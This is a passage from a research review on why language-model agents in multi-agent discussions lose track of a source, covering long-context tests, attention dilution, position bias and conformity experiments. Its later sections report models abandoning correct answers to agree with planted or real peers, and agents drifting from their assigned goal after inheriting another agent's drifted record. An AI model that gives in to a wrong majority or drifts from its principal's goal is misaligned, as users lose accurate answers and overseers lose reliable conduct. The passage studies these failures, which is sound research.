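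More recent models can handle much longer inputs. In June 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5 and other models on GraphWalks, a test that fills the context with a list of connections between the nodes of a large network. One task is to list all nodes a given number of steps from a starting node, and the other is to list a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 100 for a perfect list.

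| Model | Steps, 256,000 tokens | Steps, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

All three models do worse with longer inputs, but by very different amounts. On the parents task, Mythos 5 loses 2.5 points and GPT-5.5 loses 31.6. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI and changed the scoring and the prompt for its own models, so the table is more reliable for judging the effect of input length than for comparing the companies' models.

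GraphWalks does not isolate even the effect of length, because, as Chroma points out, a longer input describes a larger network and so makes the problem itself harder. Every connection in the input could also matter, whereas an agent asked about one clause of a contract can ignore most of the document.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports long-context performance only through ProgramBench, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs with contexts of up to a million tokens. The card does not break this score down by context length, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done better with shorter contexts.

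Length alone is unlikely to cause serious trouble for the strongest of these models in a discussion of 12,400 tokens, the total in the worked example. Mythos 5 identified parents almost perfectly in inputs about 20 times as long. If such a model contradicts a short contract after seven rounds, the content of the messages is a more likely cause than their length.

### When the task arrives in pieces

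In a conversation, a model's own replies become part of its input. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user explains a task gradually. All the tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens of context, and most fit within 8,000, so they did not test the limits of the context window.

The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made by selling his home. Later turns give the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the increase in value. The model can ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer at any turn, and only its best attempt counts.

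Across six tasks and 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when the models received it all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on math and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The rewording of the instructions explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance. In a smaller test with two models, scores dropped even when the instruction was split over only two turns.

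Of the six tasks, the summary task most resembles working with source material. The user provides documents in batches, and the model must summarize what they contain about a given question. GPT-4.1's score fell from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, while the score of o3, a reasoning model, fell only from 30.7 to 26.5.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to distinguish lost ability from inconsistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that models mostly remain able to do the tasks but succeed much less consistently.

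The definitions exaggerate this contrast on tasks scored only as right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six of the ten runs, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises to 100. The whole loss counts as unreliability, even though the model's success rate has fallen from 100% to 60%.

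The decline in these conversations appears to have several causes. Models often attempted a full answer before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on those attempts after the user had supplied the missing facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected the ones in between, a pattern similar to the U-shaped curve for documents. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the other models, possibly because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Repeating the user's earlier instructions recovered only part of the loss.

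These results show that a transcript can distract a model from the facts of a task even when no other agent has written any of it. But the models made their early attempts before they had those facts. Agents that discuss a contract usually have all of it from the first round, so their first answers should be better supported. The 39% drop is therefore not an estimate of how much performance a group of agents would lose.

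### When the request changes

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) adapted the method to include users who change their minds. The simulated user can reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (booking a table instead of finding a restaurant). Every conversation ends with a problem from an existing benchmark, so the researchers can check the final answer automatically. In the main experiment, each kind of change occurs twice.

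All nine models did worse on math, database queries and web search after these six changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 98% to 82% on math and from 51% to 40% on web search. The table shows how each kind of change affected GPT-5.5 (accuracy in percent).

| Conversation | Math | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
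| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Switches reduced performance most in math and database queries, while late details reduced it most in web search. The coding column covers only 50 tasks, so a 4-point difference is two tasks. Three other models, including GPT-5.1, scored 0% on coding after all six changes. GPT-5.1 spent most of its 100 permitted tool calls per turn looking through files and ran out, so its zero partly reflects that limit.

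GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower on math when details arrived late. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 scored 21 points lower on problems from the same collection. The two drops aren't directly comparable because the earlier study usually split its instructions into more pieces, but newer models may have become better at waiting for the facts before answering or at revising their first attempts.

Tack and colleagues also tested whether models misunderstood the current request or understood it and still failed. After each turn in the math conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user now wanted. It was right 96% of the time when the user had revised two details, but only 82% after two switches. In the database task, restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy after switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. About two thirds of the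 loss therefore seems to come from failing to work out what the user wants. The rest remained even when the request was explicit, perhaps because old requests and answers were still in the context.

### When other agents write the extra text

None of these experiments includes messages from other agents, so they can't measure whether such messages do more or less harm than irrelevant filler, such as an extract from Shakespeare. Another agent might give the wrong notice period for a contract, argue for it and report that two other agents agree, which could mislead a model more than filler would. But an agent might also quote the right clause in the latest round, which would put it near the end of the context, where models tend to use text well.

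Tests with a single user also reward models for following the latest correction, a habit that could cause errors in a group. When a user replaces New York with Brooklyn, the model should drop New York, because the user decides what the task is. But when a peer changes a notice period from 60 days to 30, the agent should check the contract. The two kinds of message can look alike to a model. In Du, Li and colleagues' debates, for instance, the agent can distinguish peers' opinions from instructions only by the wording of the prompt. A model that has learned to follow its user's corrections might therefore also follow a peer's mistaken one.

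Results from single models are still useful as a baseline. Researchers could give an agent the source and irrelevant text as long as the transcript it would otherwise read, then compare its answers with those it gives after a real discussion. If the answers were equally poor, length would be enough to explain the errors. If the answers after the discussion were worse, the difference would come from what the other agents wrote. The choice of irrelevant text would affect the comparison, however, because the models Chroma tested found the same sentence more easily among shuffled sentences than in coherent text.

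## Measurements of attention inside the model

Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so researchers can record the attention weight the model gives each part of its context as it writes. They can also change those attention weights and see whether the answer changes.

### How attention divides its weight

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates these lists in a stack of layers, about 30 in the small models that most of these studies use. In an attention layer, units called heads compare the current token with every token it can read and give each one a score *z*. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

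*w*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

An attention head assigns each token a weight and gathers information from the tokens in proportion to these weights, which always add up to 1. Every added token, even an irrelevant one, therefore takes some weight from the others.

Suppose a source has *S* tokens, the rest of the context has *N* tokens, and each source token scores Δ higher than each of the others. The source's share of the attention is then

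*S* / (*S* + *N*e^(−Δ)).

In the worked example, the document has 4,000 tokens and the transcript has 8,400 after seven rounds. If all tokens score equally, the document's advantage Δ is 0 and it receives 32% of the attention, the same as its share of the text. To receive half the attention, it needs an advantage of ln(8,400/4,000), or about 0.74. With ten agents, the transcript reaches 28,000 tokens and the required advantage rises to 1.95.

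Most questions depend on a small part of a document. Suppose the answer is in a clause of 40 tokens and all other tokens score equally. A score advantage of 4.6 gives the clause half of the attention when the model reads the document alone, but only 24% after seven rounds, when the context is 12,400 tokens long. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the general point that a growing context eventually outweighs any fixed advantage. A model can compensate by scoring relevant tokens modestly higher in longer contexts. If the context grew to a million tokens, the clause would need an extra 4.4 to keep its 24% share.

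*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies this dilution as the reason models fail to find documents in very large collections. One remedy it tests multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, which widens the gap between the best match and the rest.

*LongGuard* (2026) measured dilution directly in six guardrail models, which screen text for unsafe content. As the filler around an unsafe passage grew, attention shifted from the passage to the filler rather than to fixed parts of the prompt. When the passage was repeated as the filler grew, it received more total attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. Restating a source might therefore offset dilution in a long discussion, although the models were tested with filler rather than other agents' arguments.

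Dilution cannot explain every loss of accuracy in longer inputs, however. Du, Tian and colleagues masked the filler in their experiments so that it received no attention and took none from the facts, but accuracy still fell.

### Why position matters

Models give some positions more attention than others, even though the attention formula treats all positions alike. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave 20 documents to a small model, Vicuna-7B, and examined questions it got wrong when the answer was in the tenth document. Documents near the beginning and end received the most attention. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the documents, so it did not depend on their content.

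Hsieh and colleagues then tried to remove this position bias. They treated the attention a document receives as the sum of its relevance and a bias for its position, and estimated the bias by placing the same dummy document at each position. They subtracted the dummy's attention to get "calibrated attention." With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, calibrated attention ranked the right document in the top three 68% of the time, compared with 21% for the raw weights. Redistributing the model's attention to match the calibrated values raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the middle. The model's attention apparently did reflect which document was relevant, but position bias obscured this. The method needs extra computation for every position and doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

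One likely cause is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Information from early tokens can therefore reach the end of the text by more routes than information from later ones. With three tokens and two attention layers, there are three routes to the last position from the first token, two from the second and one from the third. With three layers, there are six, three and one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that the mask biases deep networks toward early positions. In its experiments, which support this result, common ways of encoding the distance between tokens partly offset the bias.

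The causal mask alone would favor only the beginning of the input. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also includes residual connections in its analysis. These carry each token's hidden state from layer to layer and so favor recent tokens. The resulting profile is often U-shaped, and it closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) independently derives a U-shape from the same two features.

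The mask also encourages attention sinks. Every later token can attend to the first few tokens, and *FocuSFT* (2026) explains that models learn to put surplus attention there when no other token is strongly relevant. If sinks took half of the attention in the worked example, the document's share with equal scores would fall from 32% to 16%. In one measurement in *FocuSFT*, a conventionally fine-tuned model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context, and training designed to counter dilution raised this to 41.4%.

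Training can also create position bias. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall a whole list in any order tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items did best near the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced the familiar U-shaped curve. A larger Llama model recalled nearly everything but started its answers from both ends of the list.

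Salvatore and colleagues also found that an older type of network that reads only from left to right favored the beginning of the list too, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. When they disrupted the attention layers that had strong sinks, the models lost their advantage at the beginning of the list and recalled fewer items overall, but recall of the last few items did not change significantly. Disrupting whole layers affects more than the sinks, but disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses.

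Hidden states also carry information about position. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to look up one of 50 key–value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the attention mask so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to each other, as if the pair came first. Attention to the pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, and accuracy rose too. A pair in the middle of the list received nearly as much attention as one at the beginning. They had not changed the later layers, so the hidden states must have carried the effect forward.

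The altered mask also kept the other pairs from mixing into the right pair's hidden states, which could have made that pair easier to find. But Yu, Jiang and colleagues found separately that changing a single number in each hidden state could greatly increase attention to a pair. Scaling this number improved results on position-bias tests by up to 15.2%.

These explanations are compatible, since the architecture provides an initial tendency that training can strengthen or weaken. That would fit the small position effects that Li and colleagues found in newer models.

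### Attention to an image over twenty turns

*Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct measurement of attention to a source during a multi-agent discussion. The researchers wanted to explain why one agent's false description of an image often spread to the rest. Their agents were vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and read these together with text. Each agent received the image and text from earlier agents.

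The researchers divided the context into image, system, instruction and output tokens and added up the attention each group received. The instruction tokens include what earlier agents wrote. The main analysis used LLaVA-NeXT-7B on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image.

The average share of attention on image tokens fell from 0.165 at the start to 0.099 at turn 10 and 0.063 at turn 20, a drop of 62%. Attention to instruction tokens rose, while the shares for system and output tokens stayed fairly stable. The change was greatest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models combine visual and textual information. Attention to the image peaked in these layers at the first turn, but the peak had almost disappeared by turn 20. Five other models showed the same pattern.

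Yu, Xu and colleagues tested which image tokens mattered by zeroing the hidden states of selected tokens in some layers. They focused mainly on tokens whose attention had a single peak, in the middle layers. These single-peak tokens tended to cover the part of the image that the question asked about. The table compares zeroing them with zeroing randomly chosen tokens. The model scored 85.2% with no tokens zeroed.

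| Tokens set to zero | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the random set | 51.8 | 78.9 | 84.4 |
| A quarter of the single-peak set | 42.1 | 52.9 | 84.4 |
| All of the random set | 30.5 | 59.0 | 82.6 |
| All of the single-peak set | 22.8 | 25.3 | 81.8 |

In the middle layers, removing a quarter of the single-peak tokens lowered performance by 32.3 points, compared with 6.3 points for random tokens. The single-peak tokens also became rarer during the discussion, falling from 1.22% of image tokens at the first turn to 0.10% at turn 20.

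The lowest scores in the table are hard to interpret. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%, so a score of 25.3% means zeroing the tokens did more than hide the image, and it may have disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. The gap between random and single-peak tokens is therefore better evidence than the size of either loss. Removing image tokens in the late layers hardly mattered, so a fall in attention there would probably do little harm.

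### Passing image tokens between agents

Yu, Xu and colleagues used this finding to design a remedy called ViF. It selects single-peak tokens from one agent, combines them with information from the instructions and inserts them into the next agent's context, between the image and the text. The next agent then receives some of the visual evidence directly, as well as a description of it. ViF also shifts some attention in the middle layers from instruction tokens and little-used image tokens to the other image tokens.

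Across four layouts and eight benchmarks, ViF improved the average results of six small models by 2.4% to 3.8%. Models with 32 to 34 billion parameters gained slightly more than 4% in the one layout where they were tested. ViF also reduced a combined score for the severity of false statements, as judged by GPT-5, and how far they spread by 34% to 40%, depending on the layout. It added 8% to 13% to the running time of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, depending on the benchmark, but about 5% for the 13-billion-parameter version and less than 4% for the 34-billion-parameter one.

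ViF helped more in longer discussions. With one turn, it was only marginally better than the unmodified model. Without ViF, performance started to decline at about five turns and was worse than a single agent's by turn 20, whereas performance with ViF kept improving as turns were added. This pattern is consistent with ViF counteracting a loss that builds up between agents.

The choice of tokens mattered too. Passing on averaged image features lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on HallBench, a test of false visual claims, from 53.1 to 46.7, while passing on the selected tokens raised it to 55.7. The gains don't show that restoring attention was enough, because ViF also supplies extra visual information and involves additional training that updates the language model itself. Removing the attention shift lowered the POPE score from 93.3% to 91.9%, still above the unmodified model's 91.0%, so at least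 part of the gain had another source.

### How much of the decline is dilution?

Yu, Xu and colleagues interpret the image's falling share of attention as growing reliance on text. But they summed attention over all tokens in each group, so longer messages would lower the image's share even if the model scored every image token as highly as before.

A rough calculation suggests that steady dilution by added text could account for most of the decline in attention to the image. All other tokens together received 5.1 times as much attention as the image at the start, 9.1 times as much at turn 10 and 14.9 times as much at turn 20. If the image tokens' scores stayed constant and every turn added the same amount of similarly scored text, this ratio would rise in a straight line. The actual rise was fairly close to linear, at 4.0 over the first nine turns and 5.8 over the next ten. Because the figures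 are averages over layers, the calculation can't rule out a real shift toward text.

The system tokens' stable share of attention seems to be evidence against dilution, which should also reduce attention to a system prompt of fixed length. However, the system prompt usually comes first, so it contains the attention sinks, which may keep their share for other reasons. Comparing the agents' messages with irrelevant text of the same length would also help test whether dilution is the cause.

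Even a real shift in attention would not prove that the model used the image less. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) avoids raw attention weights for this reason and estimates how much each position contributes to the predicted next word. In four language models, the contribution of recent words grew steadily with depth, while that of the first words was small and faded. This contradicts theories based on the causal mask alone, which predict that the influence of early tokens grows with depth. The paper mostly uses windows of ten words, so its results may not hold for long contexts, but they show that attention weights and contributions can differ.

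A loss of attention isn't necessarily permanent. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models in conversations about an image and, at the third turn, introduces a claim that contradicts the image. Accuracy falls after the false claim but can recover later, so a misleading history doesn't always prevent a model from using the image again.

### Measurements on text

No published study appears to have tracked how much attention a text source receives over the rounds of a multi-agent discussion. The results for images may not apply to text sources, because a vision-language model may rely on text more readily than on images, whereas a contract and a discussion of it are both text.

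The closest measurement on text is of single agents. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act over many turns in games, web shops and similar environments. As the history grew, attention to the agent's own earlier replies rose and attention to the system prompt fell, while attention to user inputs, which carry the environment's feedback, stayed fairly stable. As the agent wrote a reply, it also tended to attend to the corresponding position in its earlier replies, which is a sign of copying.

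Periodically deleting old turns reduced this copying pattern by 7% and increased attention to the system prompt. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 with periodic deletion and 54.4 with the full history. As in a debate, attention shifted from the original instructions to the transcript. But here the agent had written the replies itself, and the system prompt described a task rather than evidence to consult.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used Llama-3-8B to read transcripts written by several agents and measured the attention heads that help a model repeat earlier patterns. These heads attended more to places where the conversation's dominant phrasing had appeared than to other comparable places. The measurement helps explain why agents start to sound alike, but it doesn't include attention to a source.

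*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of blocking an agent's attention to messages from peers who disagreed with it. The comparison was replacing those messages with neutral text of the same length, which controls for dilution. Blocking removed 132% as much of the messages' effect as replacing them did in Llama-3.1-8B, 117% as much in Gemma-4-E4B, and only 80% as much in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of weighting each token separately, so an attention map doesn't show everything that influences the model's answer.

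In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) copied hidden states from a run of Llama-3.1-8B without peers into a run with unanimous, mistaken peers to find where the peers' influence arose. It arose mainly in layers 14 to 18 of 32, through the attention components of those layers. These experiments show that peers' messages influence answers through attention, but they don't measure whether the source receives less attention as a result.

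An agent may also retain information that no longer affects its answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that had given in to a wrong majority and found that their hidden states still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer.

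## Experiments that plant other agents' answers

In a real discussion, every message depends on the ones before it, so it is hard to tell how much one agent's message changes another's answer. Many researchers therefore write the other agents' messages themselves. They keep the question fixed, plant an answer that other agents supposedly gave, and count how often the model under test changes its own answer.

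### Asch's design

The psychologist Solomon Asch introduced this method in 1951 to study people. He put one volunteer among a group of actors, showed everyone a line, and asked which of three other lines had the same length. On some trials the actors, who spoke first, all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that volunteers gave the actors' answer on about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) adds that 30% of the volunteers got at least half of the rigged trials wrong.

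Asch's volunteers could see the lines the whole time, so they could check the group's answer against them. In most versions for language models, the model has no document to consult. It answers an exam question alone, then receives the same question with a little added text in which other assistants all give the same wrong answer. It can check that answer only against what it remembers or can work out.

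### How often a wrong group prevails

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). The table shows the percentage of the models' correct answers that changed to the peers' wrong answer.

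| Peers' messages | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

The peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Giving a reason made them slightly more persuasive on average, even though the reason was only that the answer fit the standard interpretation.

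The averages combine very different rates. When four peers gave wrong answers, Yi-1.5-34B changed 1.8% of its correct MMLU answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite changed 83.7%. A model's size did not predict its rate, but more accurate models changed fewer answers. The relationship with accuracy was even stronger across the 57 MMLU subjects, where models changed more of their correct answers in subjects with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.92).

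Some of the correct answers that the models abandoned were lucky guesses. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA, which has four options per question. A model that knew 16% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, and more than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that the models had kept when one peer was wrong. With four wrong peers, the models still changed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

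Stronger models also conform, but within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it favored. It then chose between two words (and two fillers) after reading that up to ten participants had all picked the word it favored less.

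With ten participants, the models picked the planted word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes written it themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never written but was close in meaning to their favorite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Several words fit these blanks, so switching words was not necessarily a mistake. But if the pattern holds for documents, a strong model would be more likely to accept a plausible misreading, such as the notice period from a neighboring clause, than an absurd one.

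### Resistance and Receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo measure two rates, because a model that never changed its answer could not be misled by its peers but could not be corrected by them either. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one.

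Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity, and every prompt that clearly raised Resistance lowered Receptivity. The strongest, adapted from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), instructs the model to reconsider the question on its own merits. On MMLU it raised Resistance from 74.9% to 82.8% and lowered Receptivity from 59.6% to 44.3%. They wrote another prompt to avoid this trade-off, which told models to change their answer only if they could name a specific reason the others were right, but it still raised Resistance by 4.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 10.7.

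The likely reason is that the model cannot tell good peers from bad ones. Four assistants who write "The answer is A" look the same whether A is right or wrong, so an instruction that changes how much weight the model gives them does so in both cases. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted the two rates against each other, the five modified prompts and the unmodified one fell close to a downward-sloping line on each test. Six points are weak evidence for a general law, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two tests.

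Whether such a prompt helps a group depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose an agent and its two peers each answer correctly with probability *a*, independently of one another. The agent is right and both peers are wrong with probability *a*(1 − *a*)². The agent is wrong and both peers are right with probability (1 − *a*)*a*². The chances to be misled therefore outnumber the chances to be corrected by a factor of

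(1 − *a*) / *a*.

On MMLU, the reconsideration prompt lowers Receptivity by 1.9 points for each point of Resistance it adds. It therefore helps overall only if this factor exceeds 1.9, which happens only when agents are right less than about 34% of the time. This estimate is rough, because real agents share many of their errors and two wrong peers may not agree with each other. Still, it shows that a group of competent agents can lose more than it gains by ignoring one another.

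Reasoning was a partial exception to this trade-off. When models reasoned step by step before answering, both rates rose on the MMLU subjects where an answer can be derived, such as mathematics and physics. Resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed clearly on subjects that depend on recall, and on GPQA and SimpleQA reasoning involved the same trade-off as the prompts. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects after they had seen the pattern, so the result needs confirmation on new questions. In their explanation, a successful derivation gives the model a check that doesn't depend on its peers. A document could provide the same kind of check, and they expect retrieval to improve both rates, but they did not test it.

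Experiments conflict on whether peers more easily mislead a model or correct it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open models and found that agreement among peers misled correct models much more easily than it corrected mistaken ones. Hussain and Nielbo's figures point the other way. On MMLU, a unanimous wrong group changed 22.8% of right answers, while a unanimous right group corrected 59.6% of wrong ones. The two experiments used different models, questions and prompts, so neither ratio is likely to hold for language models in general.

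### Answers with no speaker

A planted message attributes an opinion to somebody and also puts a wrong answer into the context. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the speaker. Six small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered a question, read a few inserted lines and answered again. In the speaker-free version, the insert was "The answer is B", repeated six times. The inserted answer was always the wrong option the model had given the highest probability.

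| Inserted text | Correct answers changed to wrong ones (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8 |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

Most of the effect remained when the lines had no speaker. Only attributing them to an expert panel clearly increased it, and lines attributed to numbered people had less influence than lines with no speaker. The effect also persisted when Hu and Qu paraphrased the lines or hid the answer options, but it nearly disappeared (15.2%) when the lines named an option that did not exist. Hussain and Nielbo's experiment has no version without speakers, so much of the conformity they measured may be a response to the text rather than to a group.

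The effect doesn't seem to require repetition, although Hu and Qu attribute it to repetition. In a smaller test with two models, a single line with no named speaker changed 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines changed 74.7%. One named speaker changed 51.3%, and six different speakers changed 62.7%. Six copies of a claim therefore had more influence than six speakers who each made it once. An error repeated in several agents' messages may influence a model even if they all copied it from one agent.

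Lines without a speaker may still carry authority, because a bare "The answer is B" could look like a correction from the user or an entry in an answer key. When Hu and Qu introduced the same lines as an unrelated random string, the rate in the two models fell from 97.0% to 52.0%, so the models did respond to what the text appeared to be. Some of the changes also reflect general instability, since models abandoned 25.7% of their initially correct answers even when the speaker-free lines stated the right answer.

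These results suggest that removing the agents' names from the transcript of their discussion would do little good, because their conclusions would still be there.

### Who the peers are

Labels can still matter, sometimes in strange ways. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open models the unanimous wrong answers of seven peers on questions that included a text version of Asch's line test. Without labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. They then told each model its own group and its peers' group. The groups were AI systems and humans, two model families, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". In some runs they added one ally who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

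| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| From the other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

Models followed their own group more than the other one, even when the groups were defined only by color. A correct answer from an outsider made them more likely to follow their own group's mistake. In contrast, Asch found that a correct dissenter reduced conformity in people, and Hussain and Nielbo found the same in models without group labels. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, the dissenter replaced one of four wrong peers, so having fewer wrong peers could explain part of the reduction. But Resistance barely improved when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, so the correct answer itself seems to have helped.

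In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. Group identity is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of errors in debates between reasoning models, though it could matter when developers mix models from different companies or give agents rival roles.

### Agents that abandon correct answers in live debates

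Scripted peers never revise their views or respond to an argument, but Wynn and colleagues observed the same behavior in real debates, including debates between models of different ability. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups they tried scored 0.8 to 8.0 points lower after debate than with a vote on their first answers. Results on other tests were mixed. The score of a group with two Llama-3.1-8B agents and one weaker Mistral-7B agent fell from 82.6% to 75.8% on school arithmetic, while that of a group with one agent each from GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU.

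Agents changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to do so when no other agent shared their answer, a pattern that looks like social pressure. However, an agent tends to be the only one with its answer on difficult questions, where it may have been unsure anyway. Experiments that plant answers avoid this problem because the researchers choose the peers' answers regardless of how hard the question is.

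The formula for the chance of being misled may also explain why weak groups lost the most. Mistral alone answered 34.0% of the MMLU questions correctly. If agents' errors were independent, a correct Mistral agent would face two wrong peers almost twice as often as a wrong one would face two correct peers. For GPT-4o-mini, which answered 82.6% correctly, the first case would be only about a fifth as common as the second. This fits the large loss among three Mistral agents and the nearly unchanged score among three GPT-4o-mini agents.

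Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they increased.

Peers' arguments can change an agent's answer even when seeing their answers alone does not. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared what agents did when they reconsidered alone, saw only their peers' answers, or read their peers' full reasoning. In 487 cases from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only the full reasoning led an agent to adopt a peer's answer. The switch corrected a mistake in 30% of these cases, introduced one in 34%, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other 36%.

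### Continuing another agent's work

Agents also read records of what other agents have done. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment fund where an agent is instructed to maximize profit while stakeholders send messages pressing it to favor the environment. They measured drift by how much of the budget was in stocks that served the wrong goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but all the newer models kept to the original goal apart from minor fluctuations.

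Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Length alone does not explain the drift well, since the same models had completed 30 steps of their own without drifting.

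The new agent also inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio, so it had to sell the wrong stocks as well as buy the right ones. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, models often invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably there after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under similar pressure.

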